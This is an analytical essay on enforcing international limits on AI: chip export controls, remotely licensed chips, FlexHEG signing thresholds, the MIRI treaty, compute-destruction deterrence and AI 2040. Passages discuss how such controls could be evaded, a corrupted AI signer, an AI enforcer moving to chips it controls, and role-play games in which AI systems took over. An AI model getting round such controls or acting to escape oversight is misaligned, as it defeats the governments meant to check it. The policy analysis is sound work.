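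These controls act mainly before a sale. In late 2026 Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China after reviewing each case. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Faisal reports that one bill in the defence package would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Another would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Withholding repairs works a little like withholding licences, because an unmaintained machine eventually stops, but it takes much longer.

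The controls are much weaker after a sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A smuggled H100 works as well as a legal one. Petrie's lock would change that, because the enforcer could withhold licences for as long as a chip existed.

The American government can already stop an AI service run by an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order in June had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the government had created a licensing system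 in practice.

The American government did not need an off-switch in the chips, because Anthropic's managers had to obey American law. The same order would have had little effect on a Chinese company running its own model on chips it already owned. The case also shows how quickly a government can use export rules to control a product, even while compliance with its official policy is voluntary. Foreign governments had no part in the decision.

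China therefore has good reason to distrust a chip that needs Washington's permission to work. It might accept one if Washington could not withhold licences on its own, but Washington would then have to share a power it now uses alone.

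## Who signs the rules built into chips: the FlexHEG proposal

Sharing control of AI chips would require deciding whose signatures a chip needs and what those signatures can change. The most detailed scheme is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it in 2025. Petrie, who designed the off-switch, and Onni Aarne wrote the report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

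### What the extra processor does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case that holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor. If somebody tries to open the case, a tamper detector wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow fuses that ruin the chip.

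The guarantee processor counts the chip's calculations and attaches a signed receipt to each result. If three chips contribute 20, 30 and 40 units of computing to a model, their processors can combine the receipts and certify only that the model took less than 100 units. A rival government learns that the run was under the limit, but nothing about how the model works. Receipts can also prove that a data centre's chips took no part in a forbidden training run, if the receipts and idle time add up to the centre's full capacity and none of the jobs belonged to such a run.

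The processor cannot detect how a result will be used. Searching a bank's software for flaws involves the same calculations whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

David Dalrymple, the computer scientist who originated the idea, wanted chips that would apply agreed rules without reporting to anyone. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) required that the hardware keep its owner's trust and contain no hidden channel for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues keep these aims but think his full version is out of reach for now. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. Inspectors would also have to examine early devices for tampering, so somebody would need to know where the chips were.

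### Verify, enforce or license

The same hardware could support three kinds of treaty. If the chips only verify, their owners can run anything they like but are expected to prove that they complied with the treaty. If an owner stops providing proof, the other governments decide how to respond. This is the power to report, but it is less intrusive than having inspectors read a company's files. It is also the part of the scheme that best fits current diplomacy. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate on AI risks.

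Chips that enforce rules block forbidden work themselves, and the rules are the same for every owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of chips that halt any job at 10^26 operations and accept its half-finished model again only after three months. A run ten times as large would have to wait more than two years in total.

Under a discretionary licence, an authority decides which owners' chips keep working. It can act on things a chip cannot detect, such as a theft or a broken promise, but it can also pick its targets for other reasons.

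| Design | What happens to a forbidden training run | Who decides in each case | What a state can do when it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | It runs, but the owner cannot prove compliance | Other governments choose how to respond | Run anything at once |
| Enforced rules | The chips block it | Nobody, once the rules are in force | Break the locks, or make chips without them |
| Discretionary licence | The authority can stop all the owner's chips | The authority | Break the locks, or make chips without them, while its licences run out |

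### Counting signatures

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for enforced rules, a group of major states or blocs act as "approvers". The factory puts their public keys into every guarantee processor. The processor accepts a new version of the rules only if every approver has signed it. Each version expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and then the chip locks. Without an expiry date, a data centre could keep an old, looser version forever. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

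Suppose there are five approvers: the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller states that share one key. The treaty could require all five to sign a new rule, or only some of them.

| Signatures required | States that must collude to impose a bad rule | States that can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

In general, if *k* of *n* approvers must sign, *k* can impose a rule and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

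Unanimity protects each approver completely, but it lets the government least worried about AI block every new restriction. If three of the five signatures are enough, three states could use a power meant for blocking forbidden training to coerce a fourth. They could slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state, or threaten to do so until it shared its technology. Requiring four signatures makes this harder, but four states could still do it to the fifth. Aarne and Petrie expect the major states to insist on a veto, as they did at the UN.

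If a new rule is blocked, the chips keep running as long as three approvers will extend the old one. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of refusing at every three-monthly renewal because of some unrelated quarrel. If one refusal were enough to lock the world's AI chips, the chance of a lock within a year would be 64%. If it took three refusals at the same renewal, the chance would be about 0.5%. The real chance of three refusals would be higher, because allies tend to join the same quarrels.

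If any single approver could extend the rules, nothing would lock unless all five refused. But an approver could then publicly agree to a stricter rule, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and run a hidden data centre under it. If extensions need three signatures, it has to find two accomplices. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to later research.

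### A licence from any one state

A licence can instead require a signature from only one of the five, so a chip stops running only if all five refuse to sign. A small country that had angered Washington could still get its licences from Beijing or Brussels.

This protects well against abuse, but it makes the licence useless against the approvers. If inspectors found a forbidden project in the United States, the American government would sign its own licences, and China would do the same in that position. The five could police everyone else when they all agreed, roughly the power the UN Charter's drafters intended for the Security Council.

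Petrie and colleagues also consider licences that a majority of governments, or all of them, must sign. If all five had to sign, any one of them could switch off anyone's chips, including another approver's. Aarne and Petrie think this mutual veto could be useful, because a state that was falling behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share its models. The veto would also give every approver power over the others' economies. None of these thresholds lets the five reliably punish one another without also letting them bully one another.

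### Would the parties stay in?

An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report models two rival blocs that have already signed a treaty. Keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each. Breaking the treaty starts a race, in which winning is worth *W* and losing is worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides with probability *c*, and that is also worth nothing. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the treaty first wins with probability *q*. Staying in is better as long as:

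*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. They write in summary that the treaty holds if the first defector has at most a 75% chance of winning. But at exactly 75%, the expected value of defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 1.0125, so defecting is slightly better than complying. The true limit is 74%, the figure in the appendix.

The 10% is a guess based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that. The 1.5 is a compromise between a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, which might value winning at 2 to 10, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it had, which would value it near 1.

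The value of winning makes more difference than the risk of catastrophe. The table shows the highest chance of winning that a first defector can have before the treaty fails.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

If the limit is below 50%, the treaty fails even when moving first brings no advantage, because each side prefers an even race to the treaty. So fast detection cannot prevent this failure for governments that value winning at 3.

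The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction, which few governments would believe. If defeat were worth half as much as the present balance, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 61%. Aarne and Petrie accept that cheating is more tempting when defeat is seen as less bad.

Even then, as in the missile example, each side also has to believe that the other will comply. Suppose a first defector has a 70% chance of winning, which is under the limit. A state that keeps the treaty while its rival breaks it has an expected payoff of only 0.405, compared with 0.675 in an even race. It should stay in only if it thinks the rival is more than 83% likely to comply. If faster detection cut the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, the state would need to think compliance only 21% likely. Quick detection therefore deters cheating and also lets a government take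 part without much trust in its rival.

A state that is far ahead has less reason to sign. Under Aarne and Petrie's example values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the treaty only 1, although they suggest that such a state might. To persuade it, the weaker side would have to offer concessions that raised the treaty's value to the leader by at least 8%.

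### Why locks may be less stable than checks

Aarne and Petrie conclude that, in most cases, chips that only reveal cheating hold a treaty together better than chips that block it. When a state openly breaks a treaty based on verification, its rivals see that the proof of compliance has stopped and can put their own unrestricted chips to the same use within days. The first defector therefore gains little, and *q* stays near 50%.

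If chips enforce the rules, a state that wants to cheat would first look in secret for a way around the locks. Suppose one approver finds a software flaw that frees all its chips in a day. Its rivals' chips would still be under the rules, which can't be lifted without the cheat's signature. The cheat could therefore use a veto meant to protect each approver from the others to keep its rivals restricted. A provision letting a majority extend the old rules would keep the honest states' chips running. Without it, the cheat could lock those chips altogether by refusing to sign anything.

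If such a flaw gave its finder an 85% chance of winning, racing would be worth about 1.15 in the model, and the treaty would fail. If the treaty used verification alone and the chance were 55%, racing would be worth 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of such a one-sided failure could be enough to make major states reject enforced rules.

Letting any four of the five approvers change the rules would reduce the danger, since four states could lift the limits on their own chips as soon as they discovered that the fifth had cheated. But they could also use that power against a fifth state that had done nothing wrong. A treaty could instead require four signatures to loosen a rule and all five to tighten one. A cheating state could then no longer stop the other four from loosening the rules, and they could not impose stricter rules on it, but they could also abandon the limits whenever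 they liked.

Aarne and Petrie name one case in which enforcing the rules would be better than reporting breaches. If even a very brief breach could cause a disaster or win a decisive advantage, the others would have no time to respond. They do not find this plausible at present, given how quickly the chips could reveal a breach. But rivals also need time to decide what to do. If a cabinet argues for two weeks before it frees its own data centres, the cheat gains two weeks, however quickly the breach was detected.

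Verification also leaves every party with all its chips. If the treaty collapses, they can turn those chips to forbidden work at once, so the race that follows could be fast and dangerous. In the model, this danger helps keep the treaty together, because a higher risk of catastrophe makes racing less attractive. That deterrent is less reassuring if a government breaks the treaty by miscalculation.

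Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course, in which owners commit their own chips to rules for a fixed time and cannot release them early. Two states could each commit their chips for a year and renew after nine months. If one failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning. They could also take turns committing a few chips at a time, much as the United States and the Soviet Union might have scrapped bombs in stages.

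### Limits on the signers

A "baseline ruleset", which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, would keep some computing out of the signers' control. A chip whose rules or licence had expired could still run anything as part of a small enough cluster, and it could always run particular jobs that the authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital, for example, could keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute among the approvers. The ruleset would remove much of the power to coerce a country by controlling its chips, although the country would still lose its advanced research.

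Nobody could force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline, because it would no longer be a guarantee if the signers could change it. An approved model might turn out to be dangerous, or the permitted cluster size might become too large. If better methods each year halve the computing power that a dangerous project needs, a cluster with a tenth of the necessary power today would be big enough in a little over three years.

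As further safeguards, Aarne and Petrie propose that governments put the processors only in specialised AI chips, never in personal phones or computers. Governments could also write limits on the processors' use into national law. Another possibility is a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. This would suit a treaty that began with severe limits after some disaster, but not one that began with mild limits and might need tightening. The strongest protection would be a permanent ban on certain kinds of unfair future rule, but this would require a definition of "unfair" that software could apply, and none exists.

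None of this helps if the hardware itself favours one side. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip locking whenever the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had doctored 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and they would almost certainly find one if it had doctored 10,000. But a spy who wants to steal a powerful model may need only one doctored device, which the inspectors would almost certainly miss.

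### How far off it is

In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne aimed for hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research. Ansari found no prototype for training runs that need several parties' signatures, and no agreement on who should sign or what happens when a signer does not reply. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker starts work. Adding the processors to existing machines might take two to four years if it went smoothly.

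The United States would have to agree to put a Chinese key in American-designed chips, and political work of this kind has hardly begun. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include off-switches, but covers only the technical mechanisms. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, since many states would not accept one authority with so much leverage. Ansari also finds that schemes for dividing that authority exist only as concepts.

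### Where an AI enforcer would fit

An AI system could advise the signers without holding a key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might one day read a laboratory's detailed records on a rival's behalf and report only its conclusion, which would protect more of the laboratory's secrets than a human inspector could. Other AI systems could write new rules and search them for flaws. Governments would still decide what to sign, but they might sign whatever the adviser recommended if the rules ran to a million lines of code, so each government would be wise to have its own AI check the rules.

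The treaty could also make an AI one of the signers. If every signature is required, this only adds another veto, like the American officer's key to a Thor missile. It is riskier if fewer signatures are enough. If an AI were the fifth signer alongside four states, and one of those states secretly controlled it, that state would have two of the five signatures. It could then block any rule that needed four signatures, and with one ally it could impose any rule that needed three. A more limited role would let the AI extend existing rules during a deadlock but never change them. A corrupted AI could then keep an outdated rule in force but could not write a new one.

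If an AI alone held the signing keys, it could act within seconds, and no government could veto the punishment of its allies. The AI could also consider a computation's purpose, which fixed rules cannot do. Aarne and Petrie point out that any trusted third party in that role would in effect hold a discretionary licence over everyone. Because only one signature would be needed, a single corrupted system could impose any rule or stop every chip.

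Governments do not seem ready to grant such a power. Udinmwen (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in November that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, although neither side explained how this would work. Withholding a chip licence could have an effect similar to such a strike on an army that runs on AI chips.

An AI enforcer would also need chips to run on. If it signed the licences for those chips itself, the states could not use the licensing system to stop it. The states would need to hold the keys for signing those licences, and to make sure that the AI could not move to chips it controlled.

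## Proposals in which states keep the use of force

Governments unwilling to let an AI system hold the signing keys could give a central body less power. In two recent proposals, an international body collects evidence and has some control over computing, but only governments may bomb a data centre.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty, drafted for MIRI, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely result of building it with present methods.

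The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how they were used and gather evidence. The body could pause a training run, and its director could tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for a vote, but either country could veto the body's decisions.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Companies had already exceeded these limits by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a French university training a medium-sized model would need permission from both countries. The council could also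 amend the treaty without the other members' votes. Even if neither the United States nor China dominated the other, they would jointly dominate AI research in other countries.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed would take about four years to train a model with 10^24 operations. But better training methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

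*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give states 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites. If monitors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. In this version, the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states would form a council that decides by majority vote.

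### From a suspicion to an airstrike

Suppose a whistleblower reports that a country in the MIRI coalition, but not on its council, is hiding 20,000 chips in a warehouse. The case would go through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the evidence | The technical body | It must pass everything to the United States and China |
| Asking for an explanation | Any member state | The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain |
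| Inspecting the warehouse | The council, by consensus | The host must open the site within 24 hours; at most 20 such inspections per country each year |
| Finding a violation | The council, by consensus | It can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips |
| Imposing sanctions | Each government | The council can only call for them |
| Sabotaging, seizing or bombing the chips | Any member government, alone | A last resort, except in an emergency |
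| Reviewing the attack | The council, by consensus | Only after the attack has begun |

A government could bomb the warehouse without the council's permission. The article on "protective actions" lets any member act on credible evidence, if the action is necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

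The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, half as many as were used to train DeepSeek-R1, could therefore expose its country to attack, although the attacker would still have to justify using force.

The procedure works much less well if the warehouse is in China. China could veto the inspection and any finding against itself. The United States could then use its own intelligence, impose its own sanctions or attack a nuclear power. If it attacked, it could veto a finding that it had used too much force. Under the annotated treaty, eight of the 15 council members could order the inspection over China's objection. China and the United States would probably be much less willing to sign that version.

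A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. Even after leaving, it could still be attacked, as could countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how early a threatened state may strike. Building a data centre is not an armed attack, so the argument would persuade few governments that did not already fear superintelligence.

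### An organisation that holds most of the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give the central body far more power. An International Organisation Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing into a few secure sites, develop AI there and let member states use it under supervision. Like the authority in the Baruch Plan, it would run the dangerous facilities instead of only inspecting them.

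The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to much of its general computing. Harsher penalties would need votes from more members. Governments would also keep the power to disable computing sites. About 30% of the members acting together could switch sites off remotely, and any state with suitable missiles could destroy a site by itself in an extreme case. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

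An organisation with most of the computing power and the best AI could easily dominate its members. The strategy therefore allows it to use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against its misuse. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. A large enough minority of states could order a pause in AI development against the organisation's wishes. As conditions stabilised, it would return computing power to its members and mainly monitor them. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, whose strong executive shared power with a council of national ministers.

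The off-switches and missiles matter most if the organisation ignores these rules, because governments could use them without its cooperation. The illustrative 30% threshold involves the same trade-off as the number of signatures on chip rules. In an organisation of 20 states, any six could shut down a dangerous project, but they could also threaten a shutdown to get more computing power. If 11 states were needed, a bloc of ten could protect a dangerous project.

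Missiles would restrain the organisation only until its AI could defeat them. According to the strategy, even a state like the United States would probably need more than three to five years after human-level AI arrives to gain a decisive military advantage. If progress were faster, governments could lose their last check on the organisation before they realised they needed it.

The countries hosting the sites might be a greater danger than the organisation's own staff. The strategy would start from existing large data centres, many of which are in the United States. If American troops seized them, the other members would have to use off-switches or missiles against a nuclear power, and engineers with physical control of the chips could start removing the off-switches.

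### Why governments might keep this power

States already have the means to use force. Scher and colleagues cite the airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. A treaty that relies on these means doesn't need the international army that the great powers failed to create after 1945.

If governments keep control of force, the decision to use it also stays with people who have some authority to make it. A president or prime minister who orders an attack may have to answer to a legislature or to voters, while few citizens would know the name of the technical body's director. Anyone who corrupted the MIRI coalition's technical body would gain secrets and could delay research, but would not control any armed forces.

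Many arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written conditions give other states a standard for judging whether an attacker has gone too far. They set short deadlines, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that rivals cooperate when they face a worse enemy, and that a coalition has to make some developers' projects impossible because those developers expect to win the race and cannot be deterred. The comparison is weakest on how governments would recognise the enemy, because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast that many officials do not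 accept. The essay concedes that the threat may seem unclear but predicts that it will become clearer with time.

### Selective enforcement, hesitation and war

Governments have enforced nuclear rules unevenly. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. No foreign power stopped them by force, but foreign powers carried out bombing campaigns against Iran and, in 1998, Iraq. If states enforced an AI treaty, they would probably also be hardest on countries with neither powerful allies nor weapons the enforcers fear.

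Governments may also wait for someone else to act. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 from the destruction of a rogue data centre, but the state that attacks it expects to lose 30 through retaliation. The group would gain 70 overall, but a state that acted alone would lose 20. The MIRI draft permits members to act but does not oblige them to. Governments could share the losses through a joint operation, if they could agree on one in time.

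MIRI replies that a coalition would rarely need force against outsiders. If the United States, China and their allies joined, almost no other country could make advanced AI chips. The coalition could offer reluctant countries access to its computing power, and block imports of AI services from those that stayed out. This is a good answer for most countries, but the states with the most chips are also among the hardest to coerce.

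A threat to attack a nuclear power is credible only if the government making it is very afraid of superintelligence. Suppose that government thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing has a 60% chance of stopping the project. An attack would then remove six percentage points of risk. If the attack also had a 4% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the government considered equally bad, it might still attack. A government that put the danger from the project at 5% would remove only three points of risk and should hold back. A rival that underestimated the government's fear might mistake a real threat for a bluff and keep building.

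Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to be willing to use limited force. But they acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs, and promises by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy argues that bombing a data centre need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion. A surprise attack on an AI programme that a nuclear power considered its best hope of security might be much more dangerous. The strategy makes missile strikes the last step, after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage, so that each side has several chances to stop.

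It would also use such threats to create the organisation. France, Britain and other European states would announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene, partly to push the United States and China into joining. The threats would therefore create a risk of war before any treaty had reduced the danger. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

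An attack would come too late if a government had already copied the finished model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before dangerous models exist, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well. They accept that leaving chips in place gives a violator a head start, and that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to leave the chips in place because governments are more likely to accept that, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to act would offset the head start.

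They also answer the objection that this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. They agree that states could misuse it, but think an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison depends on their forecast that somebody will soon build superintelligence.

### What an AI could do without coercive power

Governments can only attack projects they know about. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that small data centres and secret research are the hardest to find. He added that checking would become much harder if AI systems did most AI research, because inspectors could no longer focus on a few human experts.

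An AI system could help the technical body search its records, and could check a company's training code against the approved methods before inspectors signed. But even an accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites in a country are breaking the rules, and the AI flags 95% of those sites and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 109 sites, of which only nine or ten would be breaking the rules. If inspectors randomly picked 20 of these, the yearly limit in the MIRI draft, they would expect to find fewer than two violations. The AI would therefore have to rank the sites by how suspicious they were.

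After an inspection, the AI could draft findings that set out the evidence, its confidence level and any remaining innocent explanations. The United States and China could each run their own system on the same data, and inspectors could start with the points where the results differed. The AI could also recommend the mildest penalty likely to stop the project, such as the surrender of the 20,000 hidden chips. If a government had already attacked, the AI could check whether the targets matched those in the government's public statement. It could not settle whether the attack was proportionate, because that depends on how much risk of war a government should accept to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

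Under the MIRI draft, the analyst would have to be a model that already existed or one trained within the treaty's limits. It would be less capable than a model built without those limits, but governments would have years to study its mistakes.

As with rules for chips, officials who are short of time may accept the AI's conclusion without checking it, and here a false conclusion could lead to an airstrike. The treaty could require human inspectors to confirm the main facts before anyone used force, but a guilty state could then gain time by keeping the inspectors out. If members also had to impose whatever sanctions the AI recommended, the AI would in effect hold the power to sanction.

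## Mutual destruction of computing power: AI 2040 and its critics

Rival governments could also enforce an agreement without any central body if each could wreck the other's AI industry. Each would decide for itself whether the other had broken the rules and would punish it directly. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from nuclear attack in much the same way.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

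*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they might use cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply. The great powers could do this without a treaty, because they already have hackers and missiles.

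The essay *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* argues that if no country could build superintelligence alone without suffering sabotage, each would have to develop AI on terms that the others at least tacitly accepted. Progress would be slower, giving more time for safety research, and no single country or company could leave the rest behind. These benefits depend on the threat of sabotage being credible.

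MAIM requires a government to attack in peacetime, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after its enemy has launched missiles. The government therefore has to know how close the project is to success. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose American intelligence can judge a Chinese project's finishing date only to within a year either way. To be sure of acting in time, the United States would have to strike when it estimated that the project was still a year from success. The project might actually be two years away, and China would see the attack as unprovoked.

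The targets would also be in the rival's territory, often near its cities, so a strike could start a much larger war. One group of forecasters has proposed moving the targets.

### Which chips AI 2040 would expose

The AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and make companies publish their research. They also ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

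Under the plan, each government supervises its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) deters governments from letting their companies break the deal, because each side can destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. Kokotajlo explained the scheme in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

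Only data centres built after the deal would be exposed to destruction. Kokotajlo worries that a deal which slowed research while companies kept buying chips would make any later race faster. If the two countries were a year from superintelligence when they signed in 2029, the extra chips might put them a month away by 2033. If the deal broke down, he wants both sides to return to roughly where they were when they signed it.

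For the same reason, each country would keep a reserve that the other could not touch. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, describes these "cold storage" stashes, which would hold a smaller and less frightening amount of computing power, divided between the two countries roughly as it was before the deal.

### Codes and foreign soil

Kokotajlo suggests two ways of making the new chips vulnerable and would prefer to use both. One is a chip licence like Petrie's that only the rival could issue, so American chips would need regular codes from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. This method would not physically harm anyone, but a government might fear that the other side had found a way round it.

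The other way is to build each country's data centres where it cannot defend them. American ones would go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones to Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could march on the American sites, and the Americans inside would destroy their own chips to keep China from capturing them. The same would happen in reverse in Canada. Each side would lose its new chips without anyone firing missiles at northern Virginia, where many American data centres stand today.

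The co-author argues that the sites have to be close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one country might keep control of its own sites, or both might decide that destroying the sites was too much trouble. In each case, some of the new chips would survive into the race that followed.

Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it was a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks their opposition would not be especially hard to overcome if the money was good. Kokotajlo says another country could take Canada's place, and expects several to compete for the role because it would bring them influence as well as jobs. A host with troops outside the data centres could also seize or destroy the chips on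 its own, so the scheme would give Canada and Mongolia real power.

### What would set it off

The plan does not set a legal trigger, but Kokotajlo describes three situations in which a government might act. One side might start an intelligence explosion and ignore every demand to stop. One side might shut out the monitors, so that nobody could tell what its chips were doing. Or the two countries might go to war over something else, such as Taiwan.

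He wants destruction to do so much harm to the government that uses it that none would do so over a tariff. That government would lose its own new data centres too, and the loss would grow as its economy came to depend on them. It should therefore act only against something it feared more than that loss, and settle everything else by ordinary diplomacy.

*AI 2040* expects the deal to need this protection. One of its authors estimates a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, while *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking it at about 20%. A few of the *AI 2040* group's role-playing exercises began with such a deal already agreed in principle. Kokotajlo recalls about two games in which a new American administration abandoned the restraints and the AI systems later took over.

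### The dry tinder problem

*AI 2040* favours building new data centres, although banning them might seem simpler. Extra chips would let developers use safer methods that need more computing power, such as models that reason in readable English instead of in numbers nobody can follow. Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, which leak to secret projects, and they would support the plan's enormous economic growth. According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, Larsen accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if fast growth brings large benefits and both monitoring and MACD are reliable.

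Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubts the last condition. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. By the plan's own figures, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

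| Year the deal breaks down | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 15 hours |

These figures are probably exaggerated. A commenter on a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. But even an explosion that took three months instead of a year would leave governments much less time to react.

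Research on dangerous techniques would accumulate as well, because companies could study them as long as they published them and did not use them. A government that broke the deal could use all the banned techniques at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, and each would have to worry that another would go first.

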